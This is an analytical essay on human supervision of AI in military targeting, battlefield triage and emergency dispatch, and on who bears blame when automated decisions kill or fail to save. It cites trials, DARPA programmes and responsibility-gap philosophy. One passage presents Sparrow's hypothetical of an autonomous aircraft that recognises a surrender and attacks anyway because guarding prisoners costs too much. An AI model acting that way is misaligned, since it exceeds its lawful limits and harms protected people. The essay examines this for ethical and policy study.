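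Keeping the old level of analysis would take about 60 people, still a saving of 97 percent. Defenders are therefore right that speed and careful review are compatible, but an army gets both only if it keeps enough reviewers and does not use all the time it saves for more strikes. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That may be true of the software, but in a campaign it depends on staffing and the daily number of targets.

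Commanders could set a daily limit on targets based on how many reviewers they have. With ten reviewers on duty at all times and half an hour for each target, an army can review 480 targets a day, or 240 if two people must check each one separately. Attacks that cannot wait, such as those on a missile launcher about to fire, would need an exception. A limit of 480 would have allowed the average pace of the Iran campaign but not the thousand strikes of the first day, unless staff had reviewed most of those beforehand. That was possible because the United States and its ally chose when the war would begin. But the school in Minab was among the first day's targets, so early review would have been safe only if someone had also checked each site again shortly before the strike.

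## Supervising AI in battlefield triage, emergency calls and rescue

Requiring a person to approve every decision is harder to defend in rescue than in targeting. A medic cannot reduce the number of casualties when reviewers are scarce, as a commander can with strikes, and a slow triage ranking can lead to deaths just as a wrong one can. The ranking still needs some kind of supervision, because a casualty placed last may die before being treated.

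### Matching the software to the medic

Through its In the Moment programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been trying to build triage software that medics would trust to decide in their place (DARPA, *When should machines decide?*, 2024). The programme deals with choices on which experts disagree. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate those choices, and focuses on values and personality, whereas AI developers often focus on error rates.

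The method has four steps:

1. Medics answer triage dilemmas, which give each of them a score on several attributes.
2. Engineers set an AI to decide as someone with those scores would.
3. The medic sees decisions from this matched AI, from an unadjusted "baseline" AI and from an AI with a very different target.
4. The medic rates how far they trust each one and chooses which they would delegate to.

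In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four attributes. "Merit focus" is how far someone ranks patients by the patients' moral responsibility for the situation, and "affiliation focus" is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own unit. The other two are how much medics protect their own safety, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with those they have.

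Engineers can adjust which attributes guide the AI's decisions without retraining it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary language models and an earlier list of six attributes, including fairness and "moral desert" (favouring patients who have behaved better). The software describes an attribute in words, then prompts the model five times to decide as someone who scores high on it would and five times as someone who scores low would. It picks the answer that best separates the two sets of responses. With the best of four models, the share of decisions that matched the target rose from about half to 83 percent for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Decisions about real casualties would be harder, because the researchers wrote the dilemmas so that people would easily see which answer matched which attribute.

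These settings change who gets help first. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), an AI had to choose between a thief and a person who had tried to stop the thief. When the moral desert setting was high, it first treated the person who had intervened, citing their greater "moral merit".

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions matched their own more closely, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22 for a single attribute and 0.23 for several together. The match therefore accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they picked the matched one 85 percent of the time.

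The medics had to choose between two AIs, even if they would never hand triage to a machine, so the 85 percent figure is weaker evidence of willingness to delegate than it looks. To test that willingness, researchers would have to let medics choose a colleague or keep the decision themselves even if that meant a delay.

### Whether trust justifies delegation

A medic who sincerely wants to delegate decisions to an AI may still be wrong to do so. A medic who puts their own unit first will probably trust an AI that does the same, and the programme would count this as a good match. But the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. An AI that favours one unit would break that rule whenever someone outside the unit needed treatment more urgently, and it would do so more consistently than a medic with mixed feelings.

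The researchers can reasonably defend some of the attributes. No rule tells a medic in every case whether to stay with a patient or search for others, and good medics differ. If software must make this choice, it makes sense to copy the medic who would otherwise have made it. This defence does not cover loyalty to a unit, and it is doubtful for blame. Hu and colleagues define fairness as treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions, so an AI that considers the thief's moral desert is not fair in this sense. Blame is also hard to establish at a roadside, and an AI that acts on it would punish people without hearing their side.

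It would be better to use the measurements to find these preferences and remove them. Attribute scores leave a record of bias, such as favouring one's own unit, that a medic's decisions normally would not. An army could instruct every copy of the software to ignore loyalty and blame, and let medics adjust only the settings that law and medical ethics leave open.

Shared values also do not make an AI competent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that even when a person and an AI have the same values, the person should delegate every decision only if they totally trust the AI's beliefs. An AI with the same priorities as a medic will leave the wrong soldier behind if it mistakes a severed artery for a graze. A medic could still have good reason to delegate a narrow set of decisions on which the AI has a strong record, since this result only concerns delegating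 every decision.

Matching may even weaken supervision. People who check an AI help most when they notice things it misses, and an AI that decides like its supervisor will tend to make the same mistakes. A matched AI therefore makes more sense as a stand-in for a medic who cannot be reached than as an adviser to one who is present. McVay and colleagues list emergency back-up as a possible use. They also suggest a tool that would bring patients' priorities into medical decisions, which would partly address the complaint that the people who bear the risk have no say. Soldiers could record their priorities before deploying, but those records could not determine which of two soldiers gets the last stretcher.

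### Robots that assess casualties

An AI with suitable values still needs information about who is hurt and how badly. DARPA's Triage Challenge, a separate competition that held its first round in 2024, tests robots and drones on gathering that information.

One entrant, Team Chiron, sent out three four-legged robots and two drones. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drones searched for casualties while the ground robots examined them from a distance with cameras, radar and microphones. Separate programs looked for signs such as heavy bleeding, laboured breathing and closed eyes. Fog, dust and debris often prevented these programs from producing a result.

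The team therefore added a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that lets a program infer missing observations from the ones it has. Three emergency-medicine experts supplied the links, such as that a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding. The engineers turned strong links like this one into probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95. If a robot detected the amputation but not the blood, the network would still rate severe bleeding as likely.

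*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), an earlier paper by the team, describes the test conditions. The robots had up to 30 minutes in each of two scenarios, a battlefield and a convoy ambush, and worked without human intervention. The 20 casualties were volunteers and medical mannequins, each with nine things to assess.

| Assessments, out of 180 | Without the network | With the network |
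|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |
| Missing | 125 | 9 |

The share of correct assessments rose from 14 to 53 percent, but the number of wrong ones more than doubled because the network filled nearly every gap with an inference. Whether these inferences help depends on how medics respond to missing assessments. A blank next to "severe bleeding" may prompt a medic to check, whereas "absent" may not. The robots judged severe bleeding correctly in 12 of the 19 casualties they found, while coin tosses would have got nine or ten right on average.

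Rusiecki and colleagues want to keep a person in the loop and have the robots aid experts without replacing them. They also propose showing medics how uncertain each assessment is. Marking which signs a robot observed and which the network inferred would help a medic with two minutes to spare know what to check.

Chiron came fourth of 11 teams in that round, despite a hardware failure in a third scenario. It later scored 357 points to the winner's 728, according to DARPA's *systems competition* results for 2025. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the final in November 2026 with drones and three robot dogs, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026). The final simulated a tornado that had struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars.

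Part of the final paired the machines with medics, but its scoring did little to reward supervision. DARPA based 50 percent of the score on how well the machines located and sorted people, 30 percent on evacuation decisions, and 20 percent on severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time. Teams earned 15 extra points if the machines ran autonomously for at least 60 percent of the scenario. No measure recorded whether medics noticed the machines' mistakes, so a team with good machines could have won even if its medics did whatever the machines suggested. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well people can supervise these machines.

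Supervision is hardest when the medic cannot reach the casualty, which is also when robots are most useful. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system for this situation that combines drone video with heart and breathing rates from sensors worn by soldiers, and leaves the final decision to a person. The system recognised actions such as limping and collapsing with 85.7 percent accuracy, but healthy cadets played the casualties from a script, and the researchers used records from intensive-care patients to make some of the cadets' vital signs resemble those of injured people. A distant medic who can watch the drone video has at least some evidence of their own, as did the cadets who judged aircraft by their wings.

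In May 2026, DARPA also began looking for robots that could link up to drag the wounded to safety, splint broken limbs and inject drugs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*). A wrong injection can't be undone, unlike a bad ranking.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency call centres have better evidence than armies because researchers have run randomised trials there on real calls. In an early trial in Copenhagen, between September 2018 and December 2019, software analysed calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

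*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared calls about real cardiac arrests with and without a software alert to the dispatcher. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1 percent) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest either way, although the software had raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

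Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5 percent. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. That is probably part of the explanation, but the trial could also have shown only a small benefit, because it included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. The researchers sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which would have taken the recognition rate above 100 percent.

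Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, cardiac arrests make up less than 1 percent of emergency calls in Copenhagen, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alerts than true ones. The software wrongly flagged only 2.6 percent of the calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, but about 82 percent of its alerts were false. The whole centre received about five alerts a day on average, of which about one was correct. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so a dispatcher could not tell whether it had detected a telling phrase or misrecognised a word.

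Even so, an alert that is usually wrong may be worth following. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7 percent increase in the total. A missed cardiac arrest usually does far more harm than an unnecessary ambulance, so a dispatcher should act on fairly weak evidence unless the ambulance is the last one available.

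The protocol made this harder because dispatchers could only ignore an alert or immediately send both an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. An intermediate step, such as asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally, would let dispatchers check a doubtful alert before sending a crew.

### Choosing who gets the free ambulance

A newer trial in Sweden tested software for triage when two or more patients are waiting and one ambulance is free. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 of these situations between 2021 and 2024. They included only low-priority patients, to limit the risk of harm. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. Dispatchers then conferred with nurses and sent the ambulance.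 The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst or tied for worst.

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By staff without the software's advice | 62.5% |
| By staff with the software's advice | 68.3% |
| By the software every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

The improvement from 62.5 to 68.3 percent is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning the analysis with different random numbers could make it non-significant. The advice clearly influenced staff, who sent the ambulance first to the software's choice 80.9 percent of the time when they could see it and 54.0 percent when they could not. Some dispatchers even seem to have repeated the randomisation in the hope of getting the advice, which is hard to reconcile with algorithm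 aversion.

Staff overrode the software in about 126 of 660 situations, and by the estimate in the last row, these overrides led to a net loss of about 26 correct choices. On the break-even condition, they did more harm than good. But before the software gave any advice, dispatchers had to leave out cases in which something other than medical risk should determine priority, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold or one who already had nurses present. The trial therefore supports letting software rank patients whom a person has judged comparable, but it does not show that software could run the whole dispatch desk.

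The screen also showed whether the software had high or low confidence in its choice, but staff made little use of this when deciding whether to override it. High-confidence choices would have been correct 78.5 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4 percent, yet staff followed both almost equally often. If the software had decided the high-confidence cases and staff had decided the rest with its advice, an estimated 71.8 percent of choices would have been correct. That is nearly as accurate as letting the software decide every case, and dispatchers would still make enough decisions to stay in practice.

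Practice matters because people who only monitor a system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the work themselves, according to research cited in *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians, who worried about whether AI would be reliable, whether it would understand the context of an emergency, and how it would affect their professional autonomy.

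Neither trial shows that AI saved lives, because Blomberg and colleagues measured whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, and Spangler and colleagues relied mainly on vital signs. Much other research is at an earlier stage. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of a Norwegian tool. The review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* found few prospective studies of dispatch. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) call for real-world evaluation before services use these systems routinely, in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*.

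### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or sorts emergency patients. Tools like the Danish and Swedish ones would probably count as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so people can supervise it. Ambulance services will have to assign supervision to staff with the necessary training and authority. Those staff must be able to interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

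The Act does not require a person to approve each ranking. A service could let software decide high-confidence cases as long as dispatchers could step in. Stopping the software is fairly safe in an ordinary call centre, because staff can go back to choosing by themselves. In the Swedish trial, returning to unaided choices would have meant about six fewer correct choices per hundred.

These duties do not apply yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved it to 2 December 2027.

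The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could deploy triage robots without meeting any of these requirements. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply if a fire service sent the same robots to a train crash. A soldier and a passenger with identical wounds would have different legal protection against the same software error. Governments can argue that weapons need separate rules and some secrecy, but this is a weaker reason for exempting software that ranks an army's own wounded.

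### Two casualties and one place

Suppose a driverless vehicle with room for one stretcher reaches two wounded soldiers. Jamming has cut its link to the medic who sent it. One soldier is from the medic's unit and has a leg wound, and the other is from a different unit and has a chest wound. The software estimates each soldier's chance of survival.

| Casualty | If evacuated now | If left for the next vehicle |
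|---|---|---|
| Soldier with the leg wound | 80% | 50% |
| Soldier with the chest wound | 60% | 20% |

Taking the soldier with the leg wound gives an expected 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 survivors. Taking the soldier with the chest wound gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If the aim is to save the most lives, the vehicle should take the soldier with the chest wound, although the soldier with the leg wound is more likely to survive the journey. An AI matched to a medic with strong loyalty to the unit might choose differently.

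The view that a person must decide each use of force against people does not apply directly, because nobody is using force, though some of its arguments might still seem relevant. Forbidding the machine to choose would leave the stretcher empty and both soldiers waiting, which hardly shows them more respect than letting a machine with no grasp of what a life is worth decide who probably lives. The dignity argument is stronger against certain ways of ranking. If the vehicle left a soldier behind for belonging to the wrong unit or for having caused the accident, it would be sorting people by their supposed worth. Someone who holds this view could let the vehicle leave and still insist that its software ignore such facts.

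For people who think machines should act alone where that saves more lives, the main question is how many lives are lost by waiting for the medic. Suppose each minute of waiting lowers each soldier's chance of survival by one percentage point, a loss of 0.02 expected lives. Suppose also that the software picks the wrong soldier in 30 percent of such cases, and that the medic would correct half of these mistakes without adding any. If a wrong choice loses 0.1 expected lives, the medic's review saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015 expected lives. Waiting more than 45 seconds for the review would then lose more expected lives than it saves.

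The review is worth so little here because the two options are almost equally good. If the software may have missed severe bleeding, as Chiron's robots sometimes did, a wrong choice might lose 0.5 lives, and it would be worth waiting almost four minutes for the medic. It therefore makes more sense to wait because information is poor than merely because the choice is difficult, provided that the link is likely to return in time and the medic can see something the software cannot.

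The most practical answer comes from the view that people can supervise by setting limits in advance. Before the mission, the medical commander could order the vehicle to rank casualties by how much evacuation would help them, regardless of their unit, their nationality or any blame they bear. The order could also tell the vehicle to try to reach a medic for 45 seconds, or for up to four minutes if its sensors give conflicting readings, and then to leave with one casualty and record its reasons. Such an order would be one of Devitt's advance directives, which suit rescue better than attack.

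A directive would still miss things that a medic would notice. The soldier with the chest wound might be conscious and wave the vehicle towards the other soldier. A medic could ask whether the soldier meant it, and might respect the choice. The vehicle would load the soldier with the chest wound anyway, unless somebody had anticipated this situation.

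## Who answers when an automated decision kills or fails to save

If the driverless vehicle evacuates the wrong soldier and the other one dies, the family will want to know whose fault it was. The medic was out of contact, the medical commander had signed a sensible order, and the engineers had built software that usually ranks casualties well. All of them helped to cause the death, but none of them clearly deserves blame.

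### The argument for a responsibility gap

Such cases are called responsibility gaps, after Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally, Matthias says, a machine's manual settles who is responsible for it, because it describes what the machine will do. Operators accept responsibility when they switch the machine on, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings and could learn only by making some mistakes.

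Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software recognised the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Together, the two papers support this argument:

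1. It is fair to blame people for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. The programmers of a weapon that learns cannot predict or control what it does in use.
3. The commander who sends it out does not control which targets it picks.
4. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
5. When such a weapon kills wrongly, there may therefore be no one whom it is fair to blame.
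6. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can fairly answer for the deaths.
7. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that someone must answer for a killing, because an army in which no one does treats its enemies like vermin. The victims' relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why.

### Programmers, commanders and machines

Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. Sparrow thinks that once the weapon has learned from its surroundings, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

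Comparing programmers to parents is too kind to the programmers. Unlike parents, who cannot stop a child from learning, engineers can freeze a weapon's software before they deliver it. If they let it keep learning, they know it may learn something dangerous, even if they cannot say what. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that civil law already follows this reasoning, since a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

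The commander is a more natural person to blame. An artillery officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that the officer answers for the result. Sparrow says the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. Sparrow thinks the rule becomes unfair only when weapons really choose their own targets.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies, much as Wood does, that the commander knowingly risked a mistake. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use one of Sparrow's own comparisons to argue against the gap. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to blame. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for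 killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa.

These replies show that people can deserve blame for giving a dangerous task to something unfit for it, but not that every commander whose weapon makes a mistake deserves blame. A commander controls how much risk to take, but often not who dies. Suppose two commanders launch identical, well-tested weapons over similar, apparently empty ground, and one weapon kills a shepherd whom no reasonable search would have found. Both commanders deserve blame if the risk was reckless, even though only one has a death to answer for, and neither deserves blame if the risk was reasonable.

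Hardly anyone argues that the machine itself should be blamed. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that friction in a robot's gears is not suffering. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to war in place of a soldier. Companies have still tried to blame their machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

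### Sharing blame or accepting it in advance

Looking for one guilty person may be a mistake. If a planner and a pilot both ignore a warning that a building is a hospital, neither can use the other as an excuse. An organisation can also be responsible, a view Devitt takes from the political scientist Neta Crawford. Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths that an army's rules, training and procedures make likely, and thinks armies too often pass off these predictable deaths as accidents.

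An organisation can pay compensation, explain itself and change its procedures. Critics object that it cannot feel guilt, but these actions may matter more to the next potential victims. The bigger danger is that senior officers will blame the organisation to avoid responsibility themselves, so its responsibility should add to theirs and not replace it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), however, offers a proof that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. How much this matters to an army depends on whether its chain of command meets those conditions.

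Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that before anyone deploys an autonomous weapon, a president or general sign a "blank check" accepting punishment for whatever it does, much as a ship's captain answers for the crew. The signatory would also get the credit for its successes. If nobody will sign, the weapon should not be deployed. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept the terms.

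The proposal would make leaders more careful, but it wouldn't make them guilty, just as a mother who volunteers to serve her son's prison sentence has not committed his crime. It also wouldn't ensure that they could explain the decision. A general who accepted responsibility in advance could go to prison and still be unable to tell a family why the weapon attacked their house. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses disaster triage as well as war, distinguishes the lack of anyone to blame from the lack of anyone who can explain a decision, either to the people affected or to the public. It adds another gap, in which nobody is informed, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

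### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Some accidents leave no one to blame even without AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Simpson and Müller describe a bridge that meets every reasonable standard but collapses after rain that comes once in 300 years. They call the corresponding problem for autonomous weapons a "blameworthiness gap", and deny that it makes all such weapons impermissible.

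Sparrow can answer that accidents are exceptions, whereas a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible makes such cases routine. The bridge example also differs in an important way, since the people who cross the bridge benefit from it, while civilians under a drone get only the risk. Simpson and Müller recognise this problem and make the fair distribution of risk their main test for such weapons.

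Their most useful idea is the tolerance level, the reliability that a system must achieve given its benefits, its drawbacks and who bears them. Sometimes nobody can tell from a single case whether a system meets it. If an anti-malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate. The same applies to weapons. Suppose an army accepts one wrongful strike in 1,000 and then counts five in 1,000 strikes. If the weapon met the standard and its errors were independent, five or more would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time. The first wrongful death might have been nobody's fault, but an officer who sees the count and keeps launching the weapon is to blame for the next one.

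The argument for a gap therefore fails as a general case against autonomous weapons, but it holds for some individual deaths, for which perhaps nobody deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated decision kills someone or fails to save them, institutions do not like to say who is responsible, and the person nearest the machine is easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Elish's account, an operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure that many other people's decisions helped cause.

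In Devitt's main example, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software kept reclassifying her, and the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because false alarms distracted the test drivers, and a year earlier it had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the driver but not Uber.

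The driver had been looking at a phone and, by Devitt's account, could have prevented the death by watching the road, so some blame was fair. But it seems unfair that so little of it fell on the people who left one person alone for hundreds of miles with a car that rarely made mistakes. Uber's managers could have known that attention fades during long watches, because researchers have studied the problem since the 1940s, when British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they sat at their screens.

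Devitt's military example is the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties ranging from retraining to removal from command. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer. Devitt says nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems behind the attack. The attack is only partly a crumple-zone case, because one of those punished was a general.

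Armies already speak of "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and of soldiers whose mental state prevents them from making responsible decisions. Devitt adds a third group, "cooked apples", who are good soldiers put by their army in a position where they cannot decide well. Software might give them partial information, rush them, or steer them towards agreeing, while the decision remains officially theirs. Others may then blame them unfairly, or they may blame themselves and suffer moral injury.

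Devitt describes two other ways the work can harm soldiers. Some watch their targets so closely that killing them becomes unbearable, while others stop feeling responsible at all. The evidence comes mostly from drone crews working without this kind of AI, and in a 2019 US Air Force study only about 6 percent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder. Devitt's claim about AI is therefore still a prediction, though a plausible one. To test it, Devitt suggests asking operators at which points in a decision they felt free, capable and responsible. The answers would help designers, but feeling responsible is poor evidence of being to blame, because moral injury can make people feel guilty for things they could not have prevented.

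### Where each legal route stops

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A commander who aims at a tank and hits a bus by mistake is not normally guilty of one, even if the mistake was careless.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this requirement makes prosecution unlikely when a weapon has no link to an operator. If jamming cuts the link, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch. Because they gave the weapon only a category of target, they may never have seen what it hits. In a swarm, there may be no single decision to examine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants states that use unpredictable weapons to have enforceable duties, and the companies that build these weapons to be liable.

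The prediction about prosecutions is probably right, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in calling human control of such missions an illusion. People can intend to attack a category of targets, and an order to destroy every ambulance in a district is criminal even if software finds the ambulances. The main gap in criminal law is carelessness, including that of an artillery officer. Autonomous weapons make this old gap more serious because more of the wrongful deaths may come from errors that nobody intended.

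Command responsibility holds commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It does not cover a drone's error, because a drone cannot commit a crime, or a launch crew's honest mistake, which is not a crime. Devitt cites a proposal to define meaningful human control as the control commanders need to prevent violations by their forces. That would give commanders clearer duties before a launch, such as learning the weapon's limits and restricting where it can operate, but it would not make a machine's error a crime.

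State responsibility is broader than individual responsibility, because a state answers for what its armed forces do and victims do not have to identify a guilty individual. The state must still have breached international law, and a reasonable mistake about a target may not be a breach. Victims also have few places to sue, because foreign courts usually treat a state's military acts as immune. The state that fired the weapon also holds most of the evidence.

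Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product without intending any harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Weapons makers have more protection than most companies. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision shields contractors from many claims about design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. According to Champagne and Tonkens, the American military also certifies its equipment as fit for service, so the operator, not the manufacturer, is responsible. Commercial secrecy makes any remaining claim hard to prove.

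### A strike with nobody watching

These questions apply to the Zaporizhzhia strike, in which a Russian drone aimed at a petrol station's propane tanks killed three civilians instead. An investigator would have to ask who knew what, because the public evidence does not show it.

| Role | What did they know? | What could they change? | What must they explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the drone hit obstacles in tests | The flight software, and what the drone does when it is off course | Why they released it for flights near buildings |
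| Buyer | The test results, if anyone asked for them | Whether to accept it, and where units may use it | Why they put experimental software into service |
| Commander | Who used the station, and that nobody could recall the drone | The target, time and route, and whether to launch | Why the tanks were a military target, and what protected civilians nearby |
| Supervisor (the launch crew) | The planned route, and perhaps little about the software | The settings before launch, and nothing afterwards | Whether they followed instructions and reported faults |

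The commander's first answer matters most. If the station served only civilians and the commander knew it, the commander deliberately attacked a civilian object, which is a war crime regardless of what steered the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, but a prosecutor would need to prove only the decision to attack the station, not that anyone intended the deaths.

If the station supplied the army, it may have been a lawful target, and the case is then about risk. Suppose tests had shown that the drone hit a building on one flight in 20. A developer who hid that figure would deserve most of the blame. If the developer reported it, the buyer would deserve most of the blame, or the commander would if the buyer had passed the figure on. The launch crew would deserve little in either case unless they skipped a check, although they were the last people to touch the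 drone. The International Criminal Court can try crimes committed in Ukraine, but it would need the suspects and, to establish much of this, Russian records.

### A casualty ranked too low

In the hypothetical casualty case, a blast wounds 12 soldiers, robots examine them, and a medic at a command post has two minutes to approve the order of evacuation. One soldier is bleeding internally under body armour. The robot cannot detect the bleeding, so the software infers from other signs that severe bleeding is unlikely. The screen shows "absent", as it would if the robot had checked and found none. The software ranks the soldier ninth, the medic approves the list, and the soldier dies while waiting. In trials, the software had been wrong about severe bleeding in more than a third of casualties, an error rate similar to that of Team Chiron's robots.

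| Role | What did they know? | What could they change? | What must they explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The error rate in trials | How the screen marks inferences | Why a guess looked like an observation |
| Buyer | The error rate, if they read the test report | The contract, and whether to accept the screen | Why they accepted it |
| Commander | That one medic might have to review 12 casualties | Staffing, and the time for review | Why the medic had only two minutes |
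| Supervisor (the medic) | The ranking, but not which findings were guesses | The order of the list | What they checked, and why |

The medic had full authority to change the list, but had an average of ten seconds per casualty and no sign that anything was wrong with this entry. An inquiry that looked only at the approval would find that the medic gave it. The developer and the buyer deserve more of the blame, because they had months to fix the screen and could have known why it was dangerous.

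The law is less likely to hold anyone responsible when an automated decision fails to save a soldier than when it causes a wrongful strike. Failing to save someone is not an attack, so the law on war crimes mostly does not apply. In the United States, a 1950 Supreme Court decision prevents service members and their families from suing the government over most injuries connected with military service. A civilian patient's family could more easily sue an ambulance service for negligence.

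Choosing to use an imperfect triage program is also much easier to excuse than choosing to fly an imperfect drone over a city. Not launching the drone would have protected the civilians, but without the triage software the medic might have examined nobody in time. This doesn't excuse a misleading screen, which the developer could have corrected without delaying anyone's treatment.

An investigator would also have to ask whether the ranking affected the outcome. If immediate evacuation would have raised the soldier's chance of survival from 30 to 70 percent, the mistake more than halved that chance. If the wound was fatal anyway, the mistake did not cause the death, but someone still has to correct its cause before the next blast.

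### Which records would settle it

Neither table can be completed from memory. Investigators would need records of:

- the software version, its test results and known faults, and who accepted them
- the limits that the commander set, and the reasons for them
- the data behind the decision, including its source and date
- exactly what the screen displayed, including which findings the software had inferred
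- when the recommendation arrived, when the supervisor had to decide, and how many other decisions were waiting
- what the supervisor checked, decided and gave as a reason
- when the communication link failed, and the last instruction that got through
- what happened to the people affected

In 2026, The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, proposed draft procedures for strikes recommended by an ally's software. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Under one of the procedures, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. A later review would record the model, its confidence and any independent verification. These items are sensible, but reading them aloud uses some of the 90 seconds, so software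 should log whatever it can automatically.

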